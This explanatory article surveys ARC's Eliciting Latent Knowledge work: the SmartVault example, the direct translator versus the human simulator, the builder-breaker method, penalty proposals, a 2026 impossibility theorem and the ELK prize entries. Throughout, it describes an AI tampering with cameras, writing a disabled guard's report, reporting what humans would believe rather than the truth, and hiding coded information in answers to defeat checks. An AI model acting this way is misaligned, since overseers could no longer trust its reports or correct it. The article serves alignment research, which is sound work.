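# Direct Translator and Human Simulator: The Two Reporters in ARC's Eliciting Latent Knowledge Report

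## The two reporters, and why training data cannot choose between them

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows about the world, including facts its overseers cannot observe. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a non-profit that researches how to align future machine learning systems with human interests. In ARC's first technical report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) looked for a training method that would yield honest answers no matter how the AI represented the world internally.

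Much of ARC's Eliciting Latent Knowledge report is about two reporters that training might produce. The direct translator answers questions from the AI's own picture of the world. The human simulator works out what a human would conclude from the available evidence and gives that as its answer. The two agree on questions that humans can answer correctly for themselves.

### The SmartVault

ARC's running example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond with many sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to work the actuators, so an AI operates them. The core of this AI is a *predictor*, a model trained to forecast, from the camera footage so far, what the camera will show if the AI takes a given sequence of actions. Humans judge which forecast videos look good, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. The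 AI then searches for a sequence of actions whose forecast video that model rates highly.

Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people have to judge them by the video. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains the danger to a general audience with a plan that ends with the diamond gone and a photograph of it taped over the camera lens. The forecast video shows a diamond on its pedestal. Humans rate this video as highly as the video of a plan that stops the thief, so the search does not favour the plan that works.

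Christiano and colleagues favour adding more cameras, which would help, but they do not want to depend on them, because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat every sensor at once, and because the owner would be adding sensors to protect the diamond from the owner's own security system. A guard who walks in to check is another sensor, and in the worst case they consider, the system incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report.

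Their alternative is to ask the AI. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, its computation must somewhere reflect the tampering, because otherwise it would have forecast an empty pedestal. In this sense the predictor "knows" about the theft. A person who could never follow how the tampering worked can still understand the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", and the answer "no" is enough to reject the plan.

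To get such answers, the designers add a *reporter*, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in human language. The simplest way to train it uses only easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault and people can tell everything that is happening. They label the right answers, and the reporter is trained to match them. The designers hope that a reporter trained this way will keep answering honestly once a stronger AI makes plans that nobody can follow.

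### Two ways to answer a question

To judge whether that hope is reasonable, we need to know what the reporter could be computing, and that requires a model of how the predictor and the humans reason. Christiano and colleagues model both with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which variables depend on which and probabilities for each dependency. It can be used to infer unobserved variables from observed ones. The predictor fixes the variables for the first part of the video and the actions, infers probabilities for all the others, and reads off its prediction for the second part. A human labeller does the same kind of inference in a different net, after seeing both parts of the video and the actions.

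ARC acknowledges that real neural networks are messier than this. But it wants a training method that works for any predictor, so it rejects any method that fails for even one possible predictor. It also doubts that messiness would make honest reporters easier to train.

Below, x stands for the first video and the actions, v for the predictor's forecast of the second video, z for the predictor's internal state after inference, and h for the variables in the human's net.

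- The *direct translator* computes f(z), where f is a function that converts the predictor's variables into human ones, and answers from the result.
- The *human simulator* extracts only x and v from z. It then answers from P_H(h | x, v), the probabilities that a human would give to h after seeing that footage and those actions.

The translator fills in h with what the human should believe given everything the predictor has inferred, while the simulator fills it in with what the human would actually believe.

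The two reporters can give different answers about where the diamond is. The human's net might have one variable for its location, with values such as "Inside the SmartVault", "Inside a robber's pack" and "Out of the country". The predictor's net might instead have a separate variable for each position in space that records what is there. The function f is then simple. It goes through the positions, finds the diamond, and checks which of the human's options that position falls under. If the diamond is in a bag on its way out of the building, the translator answers "Inside a robber's pack", whatever the video shows. The simulator does not use the position variables. It runs human inference on the footage, so if the footage shows an undisturbed diamond, it answers "Inside the SmartVault".

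Nobody has a general definition of f. Christiano and colleagues say they cannot specify precisely what it should do, or even why one should expect it to exist. Their rough idea is that the predictor's variables and the human's variables each correspond to something real, and that f should chain the two correspondences together. *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced the work, described learning this mapping as the core difficulty. The mapping is hardest to learn under what ARC calls ontology mismatch, where nothing in the AI's model corresponds simply to a concept such as "diamond".

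In some cases, though, one can write f out in full, and an appendix does so for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor there holds a probability distribution over complete histories of the grid. The humans see only total cell counts, and they think in terms of a few familiar objects, such as the glider, a five-cell pattern that drifts diagonally. The translator's f is a table that matches objects to cell patterns. To find the probability that a glider will be at a certain place and time, the translator looks up the glider's pattern and adds up the probabilities of all histories that have the pattern at that place and time. The simulator converts each history into the counts a human would see, runs human inference on those counts, and averages the resulting probabilities. Each program is about ten lines long.

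### What the training scores can show

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the reporter trains on 1,000 easy cases and scores a point each time its answer matches the human label. It must then answer questions about 100 plans by a stronger AI. Five of these plans are thefts that no human could detect from the footage, although the predictor has modelled them correctly.

| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
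|---|---|---|
| Score with all 1,000 labels correct | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Score with 10 thefts mislabelled as "safe" | 990 | 1,000 |
| Thefts reported among the 100 later plans | 5 | 0 |

With perfect labels, the true answer and the human's answer are the same in every training case, so both reporters have the same loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The data therefore do not push gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network to lower its loss, toward either reporter. The outcome depends on the procedure's inductive bias, its tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. Christiano and colleagues argue that nobody has given a reason why it would not settle on the simulator, though they do not claim that it would. They look for regularizers, penalties added to the loss, that might make training favour the direct translator.

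When some training cases are mislabelled, training favours the simulator over the translator. In 10 of the training cases, a thief has hidden the tampering well enough that the labellers write "safe". The simulator models how people label videos, so it also answers "safe". The translator correctly answers "stolen" and loses 10 points. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point with a single wrong label, which means "tell the truth" no longer fits all the data, while "tell the questioner what the questioner thinks is true" still does.

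The simulator has an advantage only when the labeling errors are systematic, meaning that they follow from how people interpret what they see. A well-hidden theft produces errors of this kind. If the 10 wrong labels were accidental, the simulator could not predict them either, and both reporters would score 990.

On the later plans, the two reporters agree 95 times out of 100. The owner wanted a reporter for cases like the 5 where they disagree. Such cases may also become more common if the owner uses the simulator's answers to choose between plans, because doing so again rewards any plan that would fool a human.

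How much weight to put on labelling errors is a matter of some dispute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had described much the same problem earlier, was mostly concerned with data quality. Christiano and colleagues set the matter aside for most of their report and return to it in an appendix, where they suggest several remedies:

- One could penalise an answer only if a human is confident that some alternative is clearly better, so that arbitrary habits of labelling stop counting against the translator.
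- An AI critic could point out ways in which a labeller might be mistaken, and the labeller could then decline to judge.
- If a handful of examples decides which reporter wins, it may be possible to find them by their unusual influence on the result, and to relabel them or throw them out.

ARC thinks that sufficiently paranoid labellers might achieve an error rate as low as one in a billion. It postpones the problem of labelling errors mainly because both reporters would fit even perfect labels equally well. A method that favoured the translator on perfect data would also tolerate some small number of errors, but nobody can say how small until such a method exists. Looking for the method first seems right, though it leaves open whether real labellers could meet the tolerable error rate.

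### The impossibility theorems of 2026

In June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues formalized the argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and its reward. An answer is *truthful* if it gives the actual value of the variable asked about, and *honest* if it gives the value most probable under the agent's own model of the world. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken call is honest but not truthful. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, honesty and truthfulness coincide for agents that are capable enough and have enough information. Rewarding true answers would then amount to rewarding honest ones, if the evaluator could always tell which answers were true.

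The evaluator often cannot tell which answers are correct. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, an agent learns to label code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's judgments, and is later given code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. Labelling the code correctly and labelling it as the engineer would are both optimal policies on the training set, but they produce different labels for the new code. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that gives the evaluator's answer an *evaluation simulator*, a broader term for the human simulator, since the evaluator need not be a person.

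Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. Let Y be the true answer, E the evaluator's verdict and o what the agent observes. A mistake is learnable if the most probable verdict given o differs from the most probable truth given o:

argmax_y P(E = y | o) ≠ argmax_y P(Y = y | o)

If the evaluator E makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. "Robustly capable" here means that the agent earns the highest possible expected reward on every training distribution. The agent earns reward by matching E, so its best answer is E's verdict, even when that verdict is wrong. In the example with 10 mislabelled thefts, the translator scores 990 points, which is below the maximum, so it does not count as robustly capable. Actual training runs need not reach the exact maximum, so the theorem is better read as describing which behavior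 the reward favors than as predicting the result of any particular run.

Theorem 5.2 is the formal counterpart of the tie at 1,000 points. It assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions but would make some elsewhere, and that the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training. Under these assumptions, the strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares two goals, giving the true answer and giving the evaluator's answer. The same policies are optimal for both goals in training. An agent that pursues the evaluator's answer everywhere therefore performs optimally in training, and an indifferent strategy does not rule it out.

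The theorem is weaker than the word "impossibility" suggests. It rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it shows only that the strategy *may* output the simulator and gives no probability. The conclusion also depends heavily on the premise of indifference, and follows from it in a short step. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might output either. The paper's contribution is more in specifying the conditions under which the two goals are indistinguishable than in deducing something surprising from them.

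The theorem also assumes that the AI and the humans share the same set of variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. In the vault, the predictor would then have a variable for "where the diamond is" from the start, leaving nothing for f to translate. The theorem therefore shows a risk of simulation even where translation is trivial. It does not address ontology mismatch, where it may be unclear what an honest answer would be.

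The theorem also does not cover strategies that prefer one capable agent to another. It would not apply to a regularizer that reliably favoured the translator, and it might not apply to feedback based on the network's inner workings, which Friedl and colleagues would like others to try. It would still apply to a regularizer that only might favour the translator, because its developers could not rule out that training would produce the simulator.

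## How to test a training proposal, and why better data is not enough

When two reporters fit the training data equally well, an obvious remedy is to add cases where their answers differ. To label such a case, someone has to know what really happened even though the video would fool a person watching it. Christiano and colleagues consider three ways to produce this data and test each with a game between a *builder*, who proposes a training strategy, and a *breaker*, who describes how it could fail.

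### The rules of the game

A round has five steps, shown here with the simple strategy of training on easy cases:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy. (Train the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence.)
2. The breaker proposes a test case, a possible world in which the strategy might fail. (The predictor and the human reason with different Bayes nets.)
3. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to produce in that world. (The direct translator.)
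4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. (The human simulator.)
5. The builder may contest the scenario, by asking for more detail and pointing out inconsistencies, or by arguing that training would produce the good reporter after all.

If the builder wins the argument in step 5, the breaker has to find another test case. Otherwise the builder has to find another strategy. Since ARC rejects any strategy that fails for even one possible predictor, the builder cannot win by arguing that the scenario is unlikely.

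The builder and breaker can test a proposal without running any code. The breaker first tries to defeat a whole family of strategies at once, and the builder fills in details only if that proves difficult. Christiano and colleagues compare this to how mathematicians write informal proofs, leaving steps vague when they expect they could spell them out. The researchers hope to find a strategy that survives on paper and is ready for experiments. Failing that, they would like a test case that defeats every strategy they can think of and makes them doubt that the problem has a solution.

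To win a round, the breaker must show that the reporter gives a bad answer although the AI knows better. This requires three things:

- *The model understands the question.* It is enough if the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
- *The answer is unambiguously wrong.* The question should be about something concrete that people can easily understand, and the situation should be a clear example of it, not a borderline case.
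- *The model knows that the answer is wrong.* The best evidence is that the model correctly predicts the consequences of an event while the reporter denies that the event took place.

Suppose the AI's plan is to remove the diamond and leave a convincing fake. The predictor has modelled the swap, so it forecasts that the camera will show a diamond. It can also predict how people use the words "diamond" and "still in the room". If the reporter answers that the diamond is still in the room, the breaker has a counterexample.

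ARC has no general definition of what it means for a model to "know" something. An appendix to the report offers some further signs of knowledge, the most useful being that some feature of the AI's computation should track the fact, and the AI should predict better because of it. The swap meets this condition, but a fact with no bearing on the footage would not, and a reporter that got such a fact wrong would not give the breaker a clear win. Christiano and colleagues leave such cases aside. They think a strategy with no clear-cut counterexamples would already be very promising, even if people could still argue about what the model "really knew".

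### The operator labels the data

In the simple strategy, people watch the video, read the list of actions and label the result. The builder first improves on this by having a trusted person operate the vault by hand and try to fool the people watching. The operator, who knows what happened because they planned the trick, then labels the result.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the operator's advantage with a camera that has 100 software vulnerabilities a human could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and builds a plan around number 9. An observer who suspects tampering thinks of numbers 12, 90 and 17, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the camera is sound. A reporter that simulates this observer will answer "no tampering", which contradicts the operator's label and so counts as an error. The direct translator will answer correctly, unless the predictor also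 failed to detect the tampering.

The new data rule out a simulator of the ordinary observer. But the operator's plan, though hard to spot, uses only ideas that the observer would understand if the operator explained them. The breaker can therefore propose a reporter that simulates a much more thorough observer, one who checks for all 100 vulnerabilities and finds number 9.

Perfect inference of this kind would take too much computation, so the breaker instead proposes a reporter that does the best inference it can within the human's model of the world. On the training data, this reporter gives wrong answers only when the predictor has failed to detect the tampering. The translator also gives wrong answers in those cases, so the two reporters again perform equally well on that data.

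The two reporters give different answers when a stronger AI uses knowledge that no human has. For example, the AI might exploit a fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory, under conditions that look harmless to anyone who does not know the physics. The thorough simulator would find none of the 100 known tricks and report that all is well, while the translator would report the tampering.

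### AI assistants extend what humans know

If people lack the relevant physics, AI systems could help them learn it. Several proposals aim to do this safely, including debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling. Roughly, they train AI systems only on tasks that break down into smaller and smaller parts, until a person can check each part directly.

It is uncertain whether any of these proposals would work, but Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that they do, and that the assistants do science as well as they can and describe the results honestly. With their help, the operator could learn about the transistors, stage the memory attack and label it correctly. A simulator limited to what humans originally knew would get that case wrong, no matter how thorough its inference was.

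The breaker replies that science may take a lot of resources to acquire what the predictor has learned. Gradient descent found the predictor's model of the world by making whatever adjustments improved its forecasts. People, even with assistants, extend their knowledge through steps they understand, such as new hypotheses and experiments. We have no particular reason to expect the two processes to need the same resources to reach the same knowledge. Christiano and colleagues use AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example. Training a more powerful version of it might well take far fewer resources than training a system that could also explain why a given protein folds as it does.

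Cost matters because ARC is looking for a *competitive* solution, one that needs only a little more computation than training the same AI without the safety measure. Suppose it costs $100 million to train the predictor and $1 billion to train assistants that could teach people everything the predictor knows. A developer could get an equally capable AI for about a tenth of the price by leaving out the assistants, and ARC worries that somebody would. If the developer spends only $10 million on assistants, people will learn only some of what the predictor knows.

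The simulator that survives this round does its best inference in the best model of the world that people and their assistants can reach within the budget. Nobody can detect it during training, because nobody involved knows more than it does about what people would conclude. It fails when the AI tampers with the sensors in a way that people can't understand even with this improved model.

This counterexample is weaker than the previous one in one respect, because it depends on a guess that AI-assisted science is much less efficient than gradient descent. The AlphaFold comparison makes that guess plausible but does not measure the difference. If the two were nearly as efficient as each other, the breaker would need a different argument.

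### Humans adopt the best-predicting model

The builder can also try to close the efficiency gap by letting people use a search like gradient descent themselves. *Imitative generalization*, a speculative method for this, searches over possible changes to the human's model of the world for the one that leads to the best predictions. A trained model estimates what a human with AI assistants would predict after adopting each change.

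In the vault example, people would adopt the winning model, use it to operate the actuators, and label the results. If the search works as well as the one that produced the predictor, their understanding would no longer lag behind the predictor's. They could then stage and label attacks that even the best science humans could discover would have missed, and a simulator limited to that science would lose points.

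The builder hopes that the search will add to the human's model and leave the familiar parts in place. People would gain a better account of transistors and keep their concepts of a diamond and a robber. But the search selects only for good predictions, and in the worst case, the best-predicting model discards the familiar concepts. People could then use it to forecast the footage accurately, but it would have no variable called "diamond". They could label what the camera will show, which any simulator also gets right, but they would not know how to use the model to label where the diamond is.

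Christiano and colleagues do not think this makes the problem hopeless. They imagine aliens who are simulating our universe and give us the program, along with a renderer that lets us watch ourselves in it. Humanity might have taken tens of thousands of years to work out the rules of the simulation. With the program, we could watch it run and might, within a few years, find the parts that correspond to tables and people. The right correspondence might be obvious once we found it.

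ARC wants to explain *how* people would recognise the right correspondence for any model they might receive, not just hope that they would know it when they saw it. Without such an explanation, the builder has to search for a reporter that agrees with the labels people can give, and may find a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues conclude that richer data would have to be combined with a regularizer or some other bias toward the translator.

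### Ontology mismatch

The missing "diamond" is an example of ontology mismatch. An ontology here is the set of basic concepts a person or model uses to represent the world. For example, people might think in terms of solid objects and fluids, while an AI represents only atoms and empty space. To find a diamond in the AI's model, the reporter then needs a rule for recognising the arrangement of carbon atoms that makes up a diamond.

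Christiano and colleagues use physical examples because such examples are easy to think about, but they doubt that this kind of mismatch will occur. An AI might also use higher-level concepts than ours. For example, it might use principles about how ideas spread to predict how a society will change, without representing what any individual believes or wants.

ARC worries most about a "messy" mismatch, in which the AI's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of human ones, and may not be anything that people would call concepts. Its example is a large language model. In 2021, when the report was written, researchers could recognise some of the structures inside such models, but much of the computation had no known explanation, and perhaps no short one. If no short explanation exists, it is unclear whether a model that outputs "the diamond is safe" is expressing its own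 view or predicting what a person would say. Researchers have since developed better tools for reading these models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one that turns a model's internal states into plain-language descriptions, but is not directly trained to make those descriptions faithful.

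How far real networks depart from human concepts is partly an empirical question. Tom McGrath, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, says the relation between AI and human ontologies is part of the reason to study AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess and other board games. Chess is convenient for this because the program plays better than any human and people have a well-developed vocabulary for describing positions.

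ARC uses the term *ontology identification* for the part of ELK in which the predictor does nothing more complicated than inference in an unfamiliar model, and the whole difficulty is matching that model to the human one. Most of the report is about this part, for two reasons. The first is that ontology mismatch remains an obstacle even if debate, amplification and imitative generalization all work as hoped. The second is that the problem arose in Christiano's own earlier research. He worried that gradient descent would produce a capable agent with its own goals, and considered learning *what such an agent knows* instead of building the agent. But people who could not interpret that knowledge would still be unable to tell whether the agent's plans were dangerous.

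Christiano and colleagues say that ontology identification might be 50% of the remaining difficulty of ELK, or it might be 5%. A real predictor might also learn while it runs, or contain search processes with goals of their own, and ARC has only a rough hope of dealing with these problems.

### Is the worst case the right case?

These counterexamples describe what could happen, but not how likely it is. ARC accepts this because it worries that a method that works only while people can outsmart the AI may fail soon after the AI overtakes them in some important area. There may be little warning, and if progress is fast, there may be no time to develop another method. A strategy that worked however the AI reasoned would remove this worry. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that such a strategy for ELK exists.

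Christiano and colleagues also think that working on the worst case is efficient. Researchers can reject many strategies on paper in the time it would take to test one experimentally, and they can study failures that existing models are too weak to show. But the Alignment Research Center acknowledges in a summary of its methodology that the approach "may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML models".

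ARC might reject a proposal that would work in practice. Suppose that networks trained on human data usually learn something close to the human concept of a diamond. The breaker's last counterexample would still be valid, since a network without that concept is possible, but such a network might never occur. Labels from a well-informed operator might then be enough, even though ARC would have rejected them.

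Some researchers think that a reporter trained on easy questions will probably go on to answer hard ones honestly, or that some other method will work when people try it. One reasonable argument is that the predictor already has to work out what is going on in the vault, so the most natural way for a reporter to answer questions may be to translate what the predictor has worked out. Christiano and colleagues themselves call this "prima facie plausible". Other optimists expect ELK to become a problem only for superintelligent AI, and hope that weaker systems, which people can still supervise, will help solve it first.

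ARC replies that both views rely on hope, and that theory is useful even to people who hold them. If researchers know how a strategy could fail, they know what to measure as models improve. If experiments show a method is breaking down, it helps to have alternatives ready.

A participant in ARC's ELK contest, who later reviewed the report under ARC's announcement of it, praised the builder-breaker format but was not convinced by the case for worst-case reasoning. The reviewer thought it more natural to rank proposals by how much they would reduce the chance of misalignment, and asked what ARC would do if it believed human-level AI was two years away and still had no worst-case solution.

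The reviewer is right about decisions that cannot wait. A developer who has to choose between imperfect methods needs to know which is least likely to fail, and a list of possible failures does not settle that. The builder-breaker game is more useful for finding problems that ordinary testing would miss. Both reporters would behave well on questions that people can check, so good behaviour there is little evidence of which one a developer has. Researchers who are impressed by existing models may therefore still worry about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), thought most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about the future.

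*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a more recent ARC plan to use the structure a model acquires in training to estimate how likely the model is to fail catastrophically. Developers would then train the model to lower that estimate. These estimates are closer to the probabilities the reviewer wanted, although they apply to a particular model rather than a training proposal. The plan still addresses failures that have not yet happened, since the estimates are meant to work even if no test has produced such a failure.

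Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the opposite criticism in 2022, that ELK is too optimistic about how AI will develop. Soares expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its alignment does not. He considers a plan in which developers train a reporter alongside the AI, use it to notice when the AI starts to contemplate deception, and correct the AI by gradient descent.

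Soares sees two main problems with this plan. First, the AI's new abilities may not come from gradient descent, much as human technology grew through culture and not through changes in our genes, so gradient descent may be unable to correct what has gone wrong. Second, the AI's concepts may become unreadable to the reporter. Soares compares the reporter to a brain scanner that kept up with the evolution of mammals as far as the primates but can't interpret abstract thought about topology. A reporter that did keep up would have to be very capable itself, and developers would then have to keep it honest too.

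The report anticipates part of this objection. Christiano and colleagues expect some predictors to learn by processes of their own, and they suggest applying ELK again to whatever those processes produce, though they are very uncertain that this would work. To make unreadable concepts a counterexample under ARC's rules, Soares would have to describe what the AI is computing after the sharp left turn and why a reporter could not follow it. The comparison with evolution does not do this, so it is not yet a counterexample. Soares may still be right about a failure that nobody can describe yet, which ARC's rules cannot take into account.

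## Penalties against the human simulator, and the prize contest

If both reporters give the same answers in training, the designers have to tell them apart by how they compute those answers. Christiano and colleagues try five ways of doing this. Each adds a penalty to the reporter's loss, so that training minimises

L + λR

where L is the loss on the questions, R is the penalty, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. With perfect labels, L is the same for both reporters, so the one with the lower R wins, whatever the value of λ.

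Most of the trouble with these penalties comes from the predictor's size. Suppose R measures how much computation a reporter uses. The simulator uses a fixed amount H, because the human's model of the world stays the same. The translator uses c × n, where n is the number of variables in the predictor, so the simulator gets the lower penalty once n exceeds H/c. If H is 1,000,000 and c is 0.01 (both numbers are invented), that happens above 100 million variables. A developer who tested the penalty on predictors with 10 million variables would get the translator every time, but would get the simulator from a predictor with 200 million.

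Labelling errors make the crossover happen at a smaller predictor size. If wrong labels add E to the translator's loss, training favours the translator only while λ(H − cn) is greater than E, so the amount of error it can tolerate shrinks as the predictor grows. Raising λ helps only up to a point, because a reporter that ignores the questions has a very low R, and a large enough λ would favour it.

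### Complexity and computation time

The most obvious penalty is on the reporter's complexity, measured for instance by the sum of the squares of its parameters. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think the world works, while the translator only has to record where in the predictor to find each human concept. Training a reporter to answer a single question could widen this gap in complexity, since the simulator would still need the whole human model to answer it.

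The breaker replies with a larger predictor. Suppose the question is how many people are in the room. If the predictor represents solid bodies, the translator needs a rule for recognising a person among them. If it represents molecules, atoms or fields, the rule must connect more layers, which makes it longer. Christiano and colleagues concede that there would eventually be no further physical layers to add, but other mismatches between the two models might keep adding to the translator's task.

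Their Game of Life example shows the same growth. Doubling the number of cells in an object doubles the length of its entry in the translator's table of patterns. The human's rules for how the object behaves grow more slowly, so the simulator is the shorter program for large enough objects.

A penalty on computation time starts from a similar intuition. To answer even one question, the simulator has to run human inference on the footage, while the translator can look the answer up. But the predictor's size can also undermine this penalty. If the predictor has 10^13 variables and an answer depends on many of them, the translator will take a long time even if it does only a trivial operation on each.

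But H need not stay fixed in this case. Inferring what caused an observation can be arbitrarily hard, as when recovering a message from its encrypted form. The simulator has to do this inference from scratch, whereas the translator may be able to reuse what the predictor has already worked out. The amount of computation this avoids could grow with the predictor, and if the simulator's computation time grew faster than cn, the crossover would never happen. Christiano and colleagues therefore thought penalizing computation time was more promising than the approaches they had considered earlier.

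The breaker answers that the training questions may not require any hard inference. Encryption doesn't help if it also defeats the translator. The builder would need a dataset of problems whose answers are hard to infer from the footage but easy to read off from the predictor. ARC could not rule out that someone will find such a dataset. Even if the best reporter used translation as only one step of its strategy, researchers might be able to extract that step.

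### Answering before the video is finished

The translator should not need the predictor's forecast video, because the predictor computes the video last, after it has worked out the theft. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalizing the reporter for all the computation that goes into the variables it reads. They also penalize the reporter's own computation, since otherwise it could read only the inputs and redo the predictor's work.

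Suppose a robber hides a theft behind a fake screen, and the screen later rips. The translator can output "stolen" as soon as the predictor has computed that the theft happens. The simulator can't output an answer until the predictor has computed whether the screen will rip, because a human's belief depends on that.

The breaker reverses the order of events. A competent robber first rigs the camera so that nobody will see anything wrong, and carries out the theft only if it will go undetected. Once the predictor has worked out the rigging, it is clear what the human will believe, but not yet what will happen to the diamond. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as it can show either that the diamond will be safe or that the human will think so can sometimes stop earlier than one that checks only whether the diamond will be safe. If this ever saves time in training, the penalty may favour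 the reporter that misses the robbery.

### Working with only one predictor

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. To find out whether there is a diamond in the room, it might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, but this check would be meaningless in a different predictor. The human simulator reads only the videos, so it works with any predictor that represents videos in the same way. This suggests penalising reporters that work with many predictors.

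Nobody can count those predictors directly. The proposed algorithm instead searches for the simplest predictor that fits the reporter's answers. Leaving aside a term for imperfect fit, the penalty is

R = K(reporter) + K(actual predictor) − K(simplest predictor that fits)

where K measures complexity. A good translator reveals so much about its predictor that nothing much simpler will fit, and the last two terms nearly cancel.

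The breaker proposes a simulator that memorises what its predictor should look like. Before each answer it makes a spot check, and if it finds a different predictor, it answers nonsense, so it works with exactly one predictor, as the penalty requires. Memorising the predictor makes the simulator much more complex if the predictor takes a long description, but some enormous predictors have short ones. For example, a physics simulation can track a vast number of atoms with a few laws. A real predictor would also have to describe the starting positions of those atoms, including the ones that make up people, which is not simple. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this makes the penalty work, but do not consider the question settled.

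### Comparing answers across cases

The simulator treats each case separately, so people might detect it by comparing its answers. For example, given two nearly identical cases, it might report tampering only in the one where a human could see it.

Christiano and colleagues also describe a subtler sign. Suppose a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops them, and that repeatedly accessing one location in memory helps to corrupt the camera. The predictor has learned this, and assigns tampering a 49% chance whenever the repeated access occurs. It assigns a successful defence 1%, so the diamond will look safe about half the time. People notice the repeated access but see no significance in it, and assign tampering and a successful defence 1% each.

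The translator reports a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance of a safe diamond, and treats the two as independent. The simulator starts from the predictor's 50% chance that the diamond will look safe and splits it evenly between the two causes, as a human would, so it reports 25% for each. It also reports that the two almost never happen together, because either one is enough to explain why the diamond looks safe. Independent events with those probabilities would coincide about 6% of the time. A penalty on unexplained negative correlations like this one would favour the translator.

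A simulator could learn to pass the check by adjusting its answers until the correlation disappeared. To adjust them correctly, it must identify where human expectations are wrong, and doing this by running the predictor many times would be slow. The breaker therefore gives it a model of intermediate size. If the human's model has size N and the predictor has size 10^12 × N, a model of size 2N could expose many human errors with negligible computation. Christiano and colleagues call their argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check might still give the translator a large advantage.

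None of the five penalties works in the worst case, but ARC would still use several of them if it had to deploy a powerful AI at short notice. It would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that fails on unfamiliar cases will most likely fail by giving the answer a human would have given, so even a single report of tampering should be taken seriously. This argument fails if training rewards any of the reporters for reporting tampering.

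### The prize contest

At the start of 2022, ARC invited other people to play the builder. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that handled every counterexample published by then, which ARC summarised as nine features of a hard case. The strategy did not have to solve ELK, and ARC could still pay for an entry it had broken if breaking it required a new assumption about the world. The $50,000 was for an idea that ARC had not considered and that either seemed promising enough or needed a new idea to break.

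Entrants also had to deal with Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, which covers attempts to use extra sensors or experiments to catch tampering. If people label the data with the help of sensors that the predictor never forecasts, the simulator can learn to forecast those too. If a second AI designs experiments to expose tampering, an experiment might itself tamper with the vault, making a previously untouched vault look suspicious.

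One could try to allow for this by calling a vault suspicious only if a *short* series of actions exposes a problem, but then the most heavily rigged vault could look the safest. Suppose that tampering for 10N + 100 steps takes N steps to undo. Tampering for 200 steps would then take 10 steps to expose, while tampering for 3,100 steps would take 300, which is more than the 200 steps needed to tamper with an untouched vault.

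In the first round, ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports eight winners but lists only seven different names, one of them twice. Holden Karnofsky would have received $15,000 but was ineligible because he was on ARC's board.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, totaling $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize. Most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and ARC had not expected so many of them to converge. This may mean that the easy ideas had run out, though the entrants had also all started from the same report. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a post from January 2022, describes the contest as mostly a way for ARC to find researchers to hire.

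### What the entrants proposed

Most of ARC's replies assume a predictor beyond the crossover point, where simulating a human is simpler and faster than translating. An entrant who showed that real predictors never reach that point would answer many of those replies at once.

**A reporter that is useful to a second AI.** More of the listed winners chose this approach than any other. It rewards answers that another model can use, often to guess the predictor's activations, which are the values the predictor computes internally. It improves on some entrants' first idea, which was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state, since the simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same. A simulator can earn that reward by using the predictor's state to pick at random one of the situations a human would consider possible. In *ELK contest submission: route understanding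 through the human*, Krakovna, Varma and Kumar make the AI forecast the rest of the video through a question-and-answer bottleneck. If the answers contain only what a human would believe, the forecast should be less accurate.

The reporter can defeat this with a code. The simplest code hides information in the phrasing of the answers, and ARC gave only honorable mentions to entries that this code could defeat. Better entries restricted the form of the answers and checked that they were consistent with each other. The reporter might then hide its code in facts that the footage leaves open, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Designers can avoid irrelevant questions, but convincing footage also leaves open whether anyone has tampered with the camera, which is the question they most need answered. Such a code may be hard to compute, so ARC counted this as a new assumption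 and awarded prizes. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar suggest penalising answers that vary more than they need to, but agree that this does not solve the general problem. *ELK sub note taking in internal rollouts* likewise calls hidden information the biggest flaw in a related design.

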